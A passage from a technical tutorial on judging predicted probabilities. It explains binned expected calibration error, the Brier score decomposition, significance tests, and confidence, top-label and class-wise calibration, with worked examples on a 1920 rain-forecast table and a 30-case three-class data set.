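# Judging predicted probabilities: confidence calibration, class-wise calibration and the Hosmer-Lemeshow test

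## What calibration means and how binned calibration error measures it

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the predicted events occur. If a weather service gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, and it rains on about seventy of them, its forecasts are well calibrated at 70%. The same idea applies to a hospital's estimates of surgical risk, or to an image classifier that assigns probabilities to a thousand kinds of object.

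Calibration matters most to people who act on the probability itself. Suppose a false alarm does four times as much harm as a missed case. *Classifier calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2023) explains that the least harmful policy is then to raise the alarm only when the probability exceeds 4/(4+1), or 0.8. That works if about 80% of cases given 0.8 turn out positive. If only half do, the rule will produce many alarms that do more harm than they prevent, even if the model ranks the cases well.

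### The definition for a yes/no event

Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and let f(X) be the probability that the model f gives to a case with features X. The model is calibrated if, for every value s that it gives out,

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = s) = s.

In words: collect all the cases that received probability s, and the event happens in a share s of them.

Calibration can only be a property of many forecasts. As Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, a single case ends as a 0 or a 1, so a forecast of 0.7 misses by 0.3 or 0.7 however good the forecaster is. But if ten cases are each forecast at 0.7 and seven of them happen, the forecasts match the observed frequency exactly. The UK Met Office used to tell its readers, in a passage that Silva Filho and colleagues reprint, that a dry day after an 80% forecast of rain does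 not make the forecast wrong, and that the proper check is "a long run of days" with that forecast.

### A rain table from 1920

Forecasters took to numbers partly because words were so loose. Stallard, in *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting*, observed that some of them would use "chance" of rain for a 50% probability and others for less than 20%. In 1920 the American forecaster Cleve Hallenbeck published a table that set numerical rain forecasts beside what then happened. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce it:

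| Forecast probability of rain | Forecasts | Rains | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 80–89% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 70–79% | 7 | 6 | 86% |
| 60–69% | 15 | 11 | 73% |
| 50–59% | 13 | 8 | 62% |
| 40–49% | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| 30–39% | 18 | 6 | 33% |
| 20–29% | 31 | 7 | 23% |
| 10–19% | 22 | 4 | 18% |
| 0–9% | 0 | – | – |

(The reprint has 75% in the 60–69% row, but 11 out of 15 is 73%.)

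The forecasts are decent but tend to be too low. When Hallenbeck gave a 40% to 49% chance of rain, it rained 53% of the time, and it also rained more often than forecast in the rows from 50% to 79%. The top two rows deserve almost no weight because each holds only one forecast, so the observed frequency can only be 0% or 100%.

### Reliability diagrams and bins

A reliability diagram plots this table, with predicted probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. Predicted probabilities were too low for points above the diagonal and too high for points below it.

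The definition is hard to apply literally because most models give probabilities with many decimals, so hardly any two cases share the same s and there is no frequency to compute. Analysts therefore group cases with nearby forecasts into bins, as the table does. Equal-width bins divide the scale from 0 to 1 into intervals of the same length, but can hold very different numbers of cases. Hallenbeck's bins, for example, hold from 0 to 31. Equal-size bins (also called equal-mass or equal-frequency bins) each hold the same number of cases, so their widths vary.

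The horizontal position of each point matters less, but it can still mislead. Some authors plot each point at the centre of its bin, which Silva Filho and colleagues warn can displace it by up to half the bin's width. For example, suppose there are two bins split at 0.5. Four cases have a score of 0, and one of them is positive; four have a score of 1, and three of them are positive. Plotted at the bin centres, 0.25 and 0.75, both points fall on the diagonal, even though every prediction was either 0 or 1 and a quarter of them were wrong. Plotting each point at the mean prediction in its bin avoids this problem.

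The binned expected calibration error, or binned ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. When the probability under examination is that of one fixed event, it is the binary ECE:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |oₘ − pₘ|

Here N is the number of cases, nₘ is the number in bin m, pₘ is their mean prediction and oₘ is the fraction of them in which the event happened. The result runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. An equivalent form is easier to calculate by hand. It adds up the absolute difference between the number of events and the sum of the predictions in each bin, then divides the total by N.

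Calculating the ECE for Hallenbeck's table requires assuming that every forecast was at the centre of its row. The expected number of rains in the 40–49% row is then 15 × 0.45 = 6.75, which differs from the 8 observed by 1.25. The absolute differences for all rows add up to 6.05. Dividing by the 123 forecasts gives an ECE of 0.049, or about five percentage points.

Merging the rows in pairs, into five bins, leaves the binned ECE at 0.049. Merging them into two bins, below and above 50%, lowers it to 0.032, even though the forecasts are the same. The lower bin now combines rows where it rained slightly less often than forecast with rows where it rained more often, so their gaps offset each other. Merging bins can never raise a binned ECE, and it lowers it whenever the merged bins have gaps of opposite sign. Very narrow bins push the ECE up because each contains so few cases that chance alone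 creates gaps.

### Thirty cases and three classes

Silva Filho and colleagues also provide a small artificial data set that is useful for comparing measures because each measure can be calculated on it by hand. A classifier assigns probabilities to three classes for each of 30 cases, ten from each class. The cells below give the case number and then the probabilities of classes 1, 2 and 3.

| True class 1 | True class 2 | True class 3 |
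|---|---|---|
| 1: (1, 0, 0) | 11: (0.8, 0.2, 0) | 21: (0.8, 0.2, 0) |
| 2: (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 12: (0.7, 0, 0.3) | 22: (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) |
| 3: (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 13: (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) | 23: (0.8, 0, 0.2) |
| 4: (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) | 14: (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 24: (0.6, 0, 0.4) |
| 5: (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 15: (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) | 25: (0.3, 0, 0.7) |
| 6: (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) | 16: (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | 26: (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) |
| 7: (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 17: (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 27: (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) |
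| 8: (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 18: (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | 28: (0, 0.4, 0.6) |
| 9: (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) | 19: (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | 29: (0, 0.3, 0.7) |
| 10: (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) | 20: (0, 0.2, 0.8) | 30: (0, 0.3, 0.7) |

To get a yes/no problem, let the event be "the case belongs to class 1" and ignore the other two probabilities. Five equal-width bins, each including its upper edge, give this:

| Class 1 probability | Cases | Mean prediction | Class 1 cases | Observed frequency | Gap |
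|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 11 | 0.100 | 2 | 0.182 | 0.082 |
| over 0.2 to 0.4 | 7 | 0.352 | 3 | 0.429 | 0.076 |
| over 0.4 to 0.6 | 3 | 0.567 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.233 |
| over 0.6 to 0.8 | 7 | 0.771 | 2 | 0.286 | 0.486 |
| over 0.8 to 1 | 2 | 0.950 | 2 | 1.000 | 0.050 |

Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the cases gives a binary ECE of 5.633/30, or 0.188. Silva Filho and colleagues report 0.1873 because they round the mean predictions and observed frequencies to two decimals before subtracting. The fourth bin, where only two of the seven cases belong to class 1 despite predictions of 0.7 or 0.8, contributes 60% of the total.

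### Three choices behind one figure

An ECE of 0.188 means little until one knows how the analyst got it, and papers often leave part of that out.

This example used the probability of class 1, but it could have used that of class 2 or the largest of the three probabilities in each case. With more than two classes, these choices lead to different definitions of calibration. The most common definition in machine learning uses the largest probability. Pavlovic (2025) notes in *Understanding Model Calibration* that researchers still use it widely despite its many known weaknesses.

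The ECE also depends on how the cases are grouped. Hallenbeck's table showed that the number of bins matters, and the choice between equal-width and equal-size bins matters too. When scores are round numbers, the treatment of bin edges can also change the result. If each bin in the example includes its lower edge instead of its upper one, the five cases at 0.8 move up into the top bin, other cases shift too, and the ECE becomes 0.194. Ties are a problem for equal-size bins. Five groups of six would have to separate three cases that all have a class 1 probability of 0.1, and only one of those three belongs to class 1.

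The gaps can be combined in several ways. ECE takes their weighted average. Taking the square root of the average squared gap instead puts more weight on the large gap and gives 0.254 on the same bins. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap alone, which is 0.486 here. It suits someone worried about the worst bin, but that bin may contain only one case.

### Zero error from a useless model

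A rule that instead gives class 1 a probability of 1/3 in every case puts all 30 cases in one bin. The mean prediction is 1/3 and ten of the 30 cases belong to class 1, so the ECE is zero. It is also zero for any other binning, since there is only one score to bin.

A rule that gives every case the same probability can be perfectly calibrated, even though it cannot distinguish between cases. Checking the largest predicted probability instead of the probability of a fixed event does not solve this problem. In Pavlovic's example, seven of ten pictures show cats, and a model that answers "cat, 70%" every time has an ECE of zero. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example in which half the population has a 90% chance of the event, half has a 10% chance, and the features reveal who is in which half. A constant score of 1/2 ignores all of that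 information and is still perfectly calibrated.

In meteorology, Brier (1950) remarked in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies is not enough to show how useful the forecasts are. One also has to know how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0 or 1.

### The Brier score and its two parts

Brier's own proposal, now called the Brier score, is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. For a yes/no event with predictions sᵢ and outcomes yᵢ,

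Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (sᵢ − yᵢ)².

Brier summed the squared error over both outcomes, rain and no rain, which doubles the score and makes the worst possible score 2 instead of 1. Papers use both versions, so it helps to check which one a paper reports. In Brier's example, ten rain forecasts scored 0.19 on the doubled scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so the best constant forecast was 30%, which would have scored 0.42.

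The score needs no bins, and it is a proper scoring rule: a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. It also mixes two things, which a little algebra separates. Take all the cases with the same prediction p, and let o be the frequency of the event among them. Their average squared error is o(p − 1)² + (1 − o)p², which multiplies out to p² − 2po + o. Adding and subtracting o², as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) does in its derivation, turns this into

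(p − o)² + o(1 − o).

The average of the first term over all cases is the calibration loss, which measures how far predictions are from observed frequencies. The average of the second is the refinement loss. It is large when cases with the same prediction have mixed outcomes, and zero when each group of such cases is all events or all non-events.

For class 1 in the 30 cases, the classifier's Brier score is 0.243, the sum of a calibration loss of 0.114 and a refinement loss of 0.129. A constant prediction of 1/3 has no calibration loss, so its Brier score equals its refinement loss, 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.222. The constant prediction scores better overall because the classifier's calibration loss outweighs its advantage in separating the cases.

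Recalibration, which maps each score to a better one after training, can reduce calibration loss. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that it cannot recover information missing from the original score. Their constant score of 1/2 has a Brier score of 0.25, all of it refinement loss, which recalibration cannot reduce. Of this loss, 0.16 comes from ignoring the features, and 0.09 would remain even for the best possible model.

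The figures for the 30 cases need some caution because they rest on twelve distinct scores, three of which occur only once. An event frequency computed from one case is always 0 or 1. Estimating frequencies from so few cases inflates the calibration loss and shrinks the refinement loss. If every case had its own score, the refinement loss would be zero for any model.

Binning makes the split more stable but can make it inexact. With the five bins used above, the parts become 0.064 and 0.182, which add up to 0.246 instead of 0.243. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) explains that the binned split is exact only for a model whose predictions have all been replaced by their bin means. The discrepancy is small here, but the amount that moved from one part to the other is not, so a reported calibration loss depends on how the predictions are grouped, much as an ECE does.

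### The vocabulary of tests

ECE and the Brier score measure the size of the mismatch between predicted probabilities and outcomes. A statistical test assesses whether chance alone could plausibly have produced that mismatch. The null hypothesis here is that the model is calibrated. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. By convention, many analysts reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05.

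If the chance of rain was 45% for each of the 15 forecasts in Hallenbeck's 40–49% row, it should rain 6.75 times on average, with a standard deviation of √(15 × 0.45 × 0.55) = 1.93. The observed 8 is 0.65 standard deviations above that average, and the square of 0.65 is 0.42. Such squares approximately follow a chi-square distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of squared independent standard normal variables. The number of independent squares in the sum is its degrees of freedom, and estimating quantities from the same data usually reduces that number. With one degree of freedom, values above 3.84 occur by chance only 5% of the time. The p-value for 0.42 is about 0.52, so the row gives no reason to reject calibration.

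The test result is also weak evidence that the model is calibrated, because the test has little power here. Power is the probability that a test rejects calibration when the model is miscalibrated in a given way. Suppose the true chance of rain on those days had been 60%, 15 percentage points above the forecast. The test rejects calibration only if it rains on at least 11 of the 15 days or on no more than two, so it would detect this error only about 22% of the time.

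Many of the models that people test this way are logistic regressions, which predict the probability of a yes/no event from a weighted sum of features. If the sum is z = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, the predicted probability p is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so z is the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). Fitting the model means choosing the weights that make the observed outcomes most probable. Testing the model on the same cases used to fit it therefore affects the test's degrees of freedom.

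## Checking only the top prediction: confidence calibration and top-label calibration

A classifier with many classes gives each case a whole list of probabilities, but its users often see only the top answer, such as "cat, 80%". The probability of that first-ranked class is the model's confidence. Let Ŷ be the class that the model ranks first, Ŝ its confidence and Y the true class. The model has confidence calibration if, for every value s,

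P(Y = Ŷ | Ŝ = s) = s.

Confidence calibration means, for example, that 80% of the answers the model gives with 80% confidence are right. This is the yes/no definition applied to the event "the top answer is right". The right answer may be "cat" for one picture and "lorry" for the next.

### Computing confidence ECE

The calculation has four steps.

1. For each case, find the largest probability and the class it belongs to.
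2. Mark the case 1 if that is the true class and 0 if it is not.
3. Put the cases into bins by confidence.
4. Compute the binned ECE as before, comparing accuracy (the share of right answers) with mean confidence in each bin.

The 30 cases and the same five equal-width bins give this:

| Confidence | Cases | Mean confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0 | – | – | – | – |
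| over 0.2 to 0.4 | 7 | 0.381 | 3 | 0.429 | 0.048 |
| over 0.4 to 0.6 | 10 | 0.560 | 3 | 0.300 | 0.260 |
| over 0.6 to 0.8 | 11 | 0.755 | 5 | 0.455 | 0.300 |
| over 0.8 to 1 | 2 | 0.950 | 2 | 1.000 | 0.050 |

The confidence ECE is 6.333/30, or 0.211. Silva Filho and colleagues report 0.2117, again because they round before averaging. The first bin must be empty because the largest of three probabilities that add up to 1 cannot be below 1/3.

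ECE has no sign, so a value of 0.211 could reflect overconfidence or underconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore adds a separate measure, mean confidence minus accuracy. For the 30 cases, this difference is 0.616 − 0.433 = 0.182, so the classifier is overconfident on the whole.

Six of the 30 cases have a tie for the highest predicted probability, so the first step needs a rule for breaking ties. The table uses the lowest-numbered of the tied classes. Using the highest-numbered class instead happens to give the same ECE, 0.211, although different cases then count as right. If each tie could go either way, the lowest occupied bin could have one to five right answers, and the ECE could be as high as 0.278.

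Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, treat classes tied for the highest probability as one joint answer. Its confidence is their total probability, and it is correct if the true class is among them. Under this rule, case 14, with probabilities (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), becomes a correct answer with confidence 0.8, and the ECE for the 30 cases is 0.260. Ties are rare with neural networks, but they do occur with human forecasters, who like round numbers, and with decision trees and forests trained on small samples.

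The second step assumes that every case has one true class. When human annotators disagree, researchers usually take the majority label. Suppose 70% of annotators label each photograph in a blurred set "cat", and a model answers "cat, 70%" every time. Judged against the majority label, the model is always right, so it looks badly underconfident even though its probabilities match the annotators' votes. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) proposes drawing each label at random in proportion to the annotators' votes and averaging the ECE over 100 such draws.

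### From the half-range method to neural networks

Silva Filho and colleagues trace the idea of checking only the top prediction to a 1977 review by Lichtenstein and colleagues of research on how well people judge probabilities. Someone who chooses between two answers and then states how sure they are should give a probability of at least 50%, since otherwise they would have chosen the other answer. This uses only the upper half of the scale, and Lichtenstein and colleagues called it the half-range method. They also mentioned a version for three or more alternatives.

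Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) made the measure popular in machine learning with *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They computed confidence ECE for 19 combinations of neural network and data set, using held-out test data and 15 equal-width bins. Most of the networks classified images, but some classified news articles or film reviews. Most combinations had an ECE between 4% and 10%.

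Guo and colleagues then tried several ways to recalibrate the networks. The simplest, temperature scaling, divides a network's raw scores for the classes by a single number T, the temperature, before they are turned into probabilities. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, normally become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, but with T = 2 they become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. They chose T separately for each network to make the outcomes in a validation set as probable as possible. Temperature scaling keeps the classes in the same order, so it doesn't change the accuracy.

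Some of their results, all in per cent:

| Data set | Network | Test error | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images, 10 classes) | LeNet-5 | 15.57 | 3.02 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 6.21 | 4.60 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-100 (images, 100 classes) | LeNet-5 | 44.92 | 4.85 | 2.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 27.83 | 16.53 | 1.26 |
| ImageNet (images, 1,000 classes) | ResNet-152 | 22.31 | 5.48 | 1.86 |
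| Reuters (news, 8 classes) | DAN 3 | 2.97 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

LeNet-5 is a small, 1990s-style network. On CIFAR-100 the much deeper ResNet-110 made far fewer mistakes, but its ECE was more than three times as high, and the reliability diagram shows that it was overconfident. Guo and colleagues favour the explanation that a large network soon classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, after which it can still improve its training score by becoming more confident. They did not claim to have proved that this was the cause.

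Temperature scaling reduced the ECE in 18 of the 19 combinations. The exception was Reuters, where the ECE was already below 1% before scaling. These results are for networks from 2017 and don't show how well a current model is calibrated, although the method of measuring calibration is still useful.

### What "ECE" usually means

Guo and colleagues took the name "expected calibration error" from a 2015 paper by Naeini and colleagues, which Silva Filho and colleagues cite for binary ECE. Confidence ECE and binary ECE use the same formula with different probabilities. Since then, most machine-learning papers that write "ECE" without further description have meant confidence ECE. For instance, *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* calls the version with top-class confidence "standard ECE", and also uses 15 equal-width bins. A medical paper on a yes/no outcome may well use "ECE"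 to mean binary ECE.

Confidence ECE gives a single number and needs only one reliability diagram, however many classes there are. All the cases share one set of bins, so a modest test set can be enough. It also works when a model outputs only its top answer and a confidence, as language models often do.

For some decisions, confidence calibration is also the right property to check. Guo and colleagues mention a diagnosis system that passes a case to a doctor when its confidence is low. Suppose the system keeps only the cases where its confidence is 95%. If it is confidence-calibrated, about 5% of its unreviewed answers will be wrong. If every kind of mistake does equal harm, this error rate is all a manager needs to know.

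### How errors cancel

Confidence ECE differs from binary ECE even when there are only two classes. Suppose a model gives half of a hospital's patients a 30% risk of a complication and the other half a 70% risk. The true rates are 20% and 60%, so the model overstates the risk by ten percentage points in both groups, and its binary ECE is 0.1.

| Predicted risk | True rate | Top answer | Confidence | Accuracy |
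|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | no complication | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | complication | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The confidence is 0.7 for every patient, and the average accuracy is also 0.7, so the confidence ECE is zero. Because the model overstates the risk, it is underconfident when it answers "no complication" and overconfident when it answers "complication", and the two errors cancel. More data or narrower bins would not reveal the problem, because all the patients have the same confidence. The error still matters, because a rule to treat anyone whose predicted risk is above 65% would treat the whole second group, whose true risk is 60%.

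With more classes, the errors can be larger. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) gives an example with two equally common kinds of patient. The model predicts disease 1 for the first kind and disease 2 for the second, each time with a confidence of 0.6. The first prediction is right 20% of the time and the second is always right. Overall accuracy is 60%, so the confidence ECE is again zero, although the confidence is off by 0.4 for both kinds of patient.

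Gupta and Ramdas give the example of a patient who is told "disease 1, 60%". The patient wants to know what fraction of people given the same diagnosis at the same confidence really have disease 1. Confidence calibration means only that 60% of all patients told "60%" have the disease the model named for them, whichever disease that was.

### Top-label calibration

Their remedy is to separate the cases by predicted class as well. A model has top-label calibration if, for every class k that it predicts and every confidence s,

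P(Y = k | Ŷ = k, Ŝ = s) = s.

To compute the top-label ECE, we sort the cases by predicted class, bin each group by confidence, and average the gaps over all the bins, weighting each bin by its number of cases. It is 0.1 for the hospital and 0.4 for the two diseases. With two classes, the predicted class and the confidence together determine the original risk score, so top-label calibration is the same as the binary definition.

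A model with top-label calibration also has confidence calibration. If the answers at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time for each predicted class, they are right 80% of the time overall. The converse is false, as both examples show. Merging the bins of the different classes turns top-label ECE into confidence ECE. Merging never raises a binned ECE, so top-label ECE is always at least as large as confidence ECE.

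For the 30 cases the top-label ECE is 0.231, against 0.211. The difference is easiest to see for confidences of 0.7 and 0.8:

| Predicted class | Cases | Mean confidence | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.771 | 2 | 0.286 |
| 2 | 0 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 4 | 0.725 | 3 | 0.750 |
| All | 11 | 0.755 | 5 | 0.455 |

In this sample, the overconfidence is all in class 1, and the confidence for class 3 is about right. The bottom row hides this difference, making all confident answers look about 30 points too confident. A user who knew the difference would distrust a confident "class 1" but accept a confident "class 3".

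Eleven cases are weak evidence for such a policy. If the two classes really had the same accuracy, a split at least this favourable to class 3 would occur about 20% of the time. The top-label ECE also depends more on the rule for ties than the confidence ECE does. Giving ties to the highest-numbered class raises the top-label ECE from 0.231 to 0.276 but leaves the confidence ECE at 0.211.

Top-label calibration still leaves the other probabilities unchecked. In an example from Resin and colleagues, a model always gives three classes the probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, while their true frequencies are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The model always predicts class 1 with 40% confidence and is right 40% of the time, so it passes both checks. But class 2 is more common than class 1, and class 3 occurs only a third as often as predicted.

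### Turning many classes into yes/no checks

Gupta and Ramdas point out that several definitions of calibration for many classes amount to a set of ordinary yes/no checks. The definitions differ in which cases go into each check, which score is used for each case, and what counts as the event.

| Definition | Number of checks | Cases in each check | Score | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | one | all | confidence | the top answer is right |
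| Top-label calibration | one per class | those the model assigns to class k | confidence | the case belongs to class k |
| Class-wise calibration | one per class | all | probability of class k | the case belongs to class k |

The same checks also work for lower-ranked classes. For the second-ranked class, for example, one can pool all cases or group them by which class is ranked second. Full-vector calibration does not fit this scheme because it compares whole lists of probabilities at once.

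Checking only the top prediction makes any tool for yes/no predictions usable with many classes, including reliability diagrams, ECE and recalibration methods such as histogram binning. Histogram binning replaces every score in a bin with the frequency of the event in that bin. To recalibrate for top-label calibration, one runs histogram binning separately on the cases that the model assigns to each class.

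### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

For each of the two data sets, Gupta and Ramdas tested this on four image networks that other researchers had trained. They used 5,000 images for recalibration and 10,000 for testing. On CIFAR-10, the top-label ECE was often two to three times the confidence ECE. The ratio depended on the network and the number of bins, which they varied from 5 to 25.

They looked more closely at one network, a ResNet-50, using ten bins. Between 0.5 and 0.6, its mean confidence was 0.545 and its accuracy was almost the same. Within that bin, however, it was right only about 20% of the time when it predicted one of the classes and about 90% of the time when it predicted another. This looks like the two-disease example in real data, but it probably rests on very few images, because nearly 92% of the test images had a confidence of at least 0.9. The lower bins held little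 more than 800 images in total, an average of around ten per class in each bin.

The result in the top bin is less striking but more reliable. The overall gap in that bin was about one percentage point, but it was about five points for one class, which the network predicted with high confidence for about 800 images.

With 15 bins, the top-label ECE before and after recalibration was as follows. Each range covers the four networks.

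| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.023–0.029 | 0.103–0.127 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022–0.027 | 0.103–0.121 |
| Histogram binning for each predicted class | 0.018–0.021 | 0.129–0.145 |
| Histogram binning for each class on all cases, then rescaling so that probabilities add up to 1 | 0.012–0.020 | 0.070–0.093 |

Temperature scaling changed little. The networks had been trained with a method that already favoured good calibration, and a single temperature cannot raise the confidence for one class while lowering it for another. Recalibrating each predicted class separately improved calibration on CIFAR-10 but worsened it on CIFAR-100. Gupta and Ramdas suspect that some classes were too rare. The sample size supports this explanation, since 5,000 images spread over 100 predicted classes and 15 bins leave about three per bin, too few to estimate a frequency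 reliably.

### The cost in data

The same shortage affects measurements of top-label calibration. The 10,000 test images of CIFAR-100 average about seven for each combination of class and bin. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated at 70% confidence, its accuracy on seven images will differ from 70% by about 14 percentage points on average, by chance. Most images have higher confidences, where chance gaps are smaller, but some of the 0.10 to 0.13 in the table is probably noise. For ImageNet, 15 bins for each of 1,000 classes would make 15,000 bins, so the 25,000 test images that Guo and colleagues had would average fewer than two per bin.

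Confidence ECE and top-label ECE are therefore hard to compare directly. Top-label ECE may be higher because errors in different classes cancel in confidence ECE, or because top-label ECE uses smaller bins, which produce larger gaps by chance. A section below covers the choice of bins and sample size.

One partial solution is to fix the number of cases per bin instead of the number of bins. Gupta and Ramdas recommend 50 to 150 cases per bin for recalibration. They used 100 per bin on a data set of forest types, where the model predicted the rarest class for only 183 of the 40,671 calibration cases. That class got a single bin, while common classes got many. After recalibration, the top-label ECE was fairly even across classes. Using 50 bins for every class instead gave a lower ECE for common classes but a higher one for rare classes. However, a single bin cannot show whether the model is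 too confident at 0.9 and too cautious at 0.5 when it predicts a rare class.

### Two meanings of "top-label"

Anyone who reads this literature has to check the definitions, because many authors use "top-label calibration" for plain confidence calibration. Gupta and Ramdas knew of such papers when they chose the name and added a remark to set their own definition apart. It did not settle the matter:

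- Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, define top-label calibration by the confidence alone and credit it to Guo and colleagues. They use "confidence calibration" as the general term for the whole field.
- *Calibratable Disambiguation Loss for Multi-Instance Partial-Label Learning* (2025) has a "top-label calibration error" that also ignores which class the model predicted.
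- Resin and colleagues complain of a "perplexing variety of names" and call Gupta and Ramdas's version "class-wise confidence calibration". That is easy to confuse with class-wise calibration, which is something else.

It is faster to tell which kind of calibration a paper means from its formula than from the name it uses. The formula defines confidence calibration if only the confidence is to the right of the vertical bar, and top-label calibration, in the sense used here, if the predicted class is also there.

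Software documentation has the same problem. TorchMetrics' *Calibration Error*, which documents a widely used Python function, puts the heading "Top-label Calibration Error" above a formula for confidence ECE. Its three-class worked example gives 0.2 under both definitions, so it does not help readers tell them apart.

The two-class function in version 0.11.2 is even more confusing. The text again describes accuracy and confidence, but the example only makes sense if the function bins the probability of the positive class, as binary ECE does. The example's five predictions are 0.25, 0.25, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.75, and the last three cases are positive. With two bins, the ECE is 0.29 whether the function uses confidence or the positive-class probability. But the largest gap in any bin would be 0.29 with confidence and 0.317 with the positive-class probability, and TorchMetrics prints 0.3167.

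Ten invented cases with three classes can show whether a multiclass ECE function computes confidence ECE or top-label ECE. Every case has a confidence of 0.6. The model predicts class 1 for five cases and is right once, and it predicts class 2 for the other five and is right every time. A result of 0 means the function computes confidence ECE, and 0.4 means it computes top-label ECE.

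## Checking every class: class-wise calibration

Confidence calibration and top-label calibration check only the largest probability, but a smaller one may matter more. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) imagine a diagnosis system that gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of one of many other conditions. The doctor may well decide what to do next based on the 10% chance of aggressive cancer.

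Class-wise calibration applies the yes/no definition to each class in turn. Let Sⱼ be the probability that the model gives to class j. For every class j and every value s,

P(Y = j | Sⱼ = s) = s.

Class-wise calibration requires 10% of all patients given a 10% chance of aggressive cancer to have it, whichever other classes the model gave higher probabilities. With two classes, this is the same as the binary definition of calibration, because the probability of one class determines that of the other.

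### From a recalibration method to a measure

Class-wise calibration grew out of a method for recalibrating models. Until 2002, the available methods worked only for two classes. Zadrozny and Elkan (2002), in *Transforming classifier scores into accurate multiclass probability estimates*, split a problem with many classes into yes/no problems, recalibrated each one and combined the results. Combining them can undo some of the recalibration. If the three recalibrated probabilities for a case are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, they add up to 1.2, so each must be divided by 1.2 to make the total 1. This gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which may no longer be calibrated.

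The measure came 17 years later. In 2019 Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues, in *Beyond temperature scaling*, defined class-wise ECE as the average of the binary ECEs of the K classes:

class-wise ECE = (1/K) Σⱼ ECEⱼ

Other researchers proposed similar measures that year. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, called the same formula static calibration error. Kumar and colleagues proposed the marginal calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap and allows a different weight for each class. They abbreviate it to MCE, as does *Making Heads and Tails of Models with Marginal Calibration for Sparse Tagsets* (2021), but in most other papers MCE means the maximum calibration error.

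*Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, an introduction from November 2026, still describes confidence ECE as the metric that publications commonly report, so class-wise ECE has not replaced it.

### Computing class-wise ECE

1. Choose a class j. Mark each case 1 if it belongs to that class and 0 if it does not.
2. Put all the cases into bins by their probability for class j, and compute the binary ECE.
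3. Repeat this for every class.
4. Average the results.

For class 1 of the 30 cases, the binary ECE was 0.188. The same five equal-width bins give this for the other two classes:

| Probability of the class | Class 2: cases | Mean prediction | Observed frequency | Class 3: cases | Mean prediction | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 15 | 0.100 | 0.333 | 11 | 0.100 | 0.364 |
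| over 0.2 to 0.4 | 12 | 0.347 | 0.333 | 11 | 0.352 | 0.182 |
| over 0.4 to 0.6 | 3 | 0.567 | 0.333 | 4 | 0.550 | 0.250 |
| over 0.6 to 0.8 | 0 | – | – | 4 | 0.725 | 0.750 |
| over 0.8 to 1 | 0 | – | – | 0 | – | – |

The class errors are 0.146 for class 2 and 0.202 for class 3, so the class-wise ECE is 0.179. This is lower than the confidence ECE of 0.211, but the comparison means little because the two numbers average different quantities.

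Most of the error for class 2 comes from the lowest bin, where the predicted probabilities add up to 1.5 cases of class 2 but there were five. The classifier did not rank class 2 first in any of the bin's 15 cases, so confidence ECE uses none of these probabilities. One of the five, case 12, had a predicted probability of exactly zero for class 2. Taken literally, that zero is enough to prove that the classifier is not calibrated.

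Lane lists a cruder check that needs no bins, which compares each class's average predicted probability with its overall frequency. Over the 30 predictions, the probabilities add up to 12.6 for class 1, 7.4 for class 2 and 10.1 for class 3, while each class has ten actual cases. Class 3 looks almost perfectly calibrated by this check, yet it has the largest ECE. Its probabilities are too low at the bottom of the scale and too high in the middle, and the two errors cancel in the total.

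### What the top answer hides

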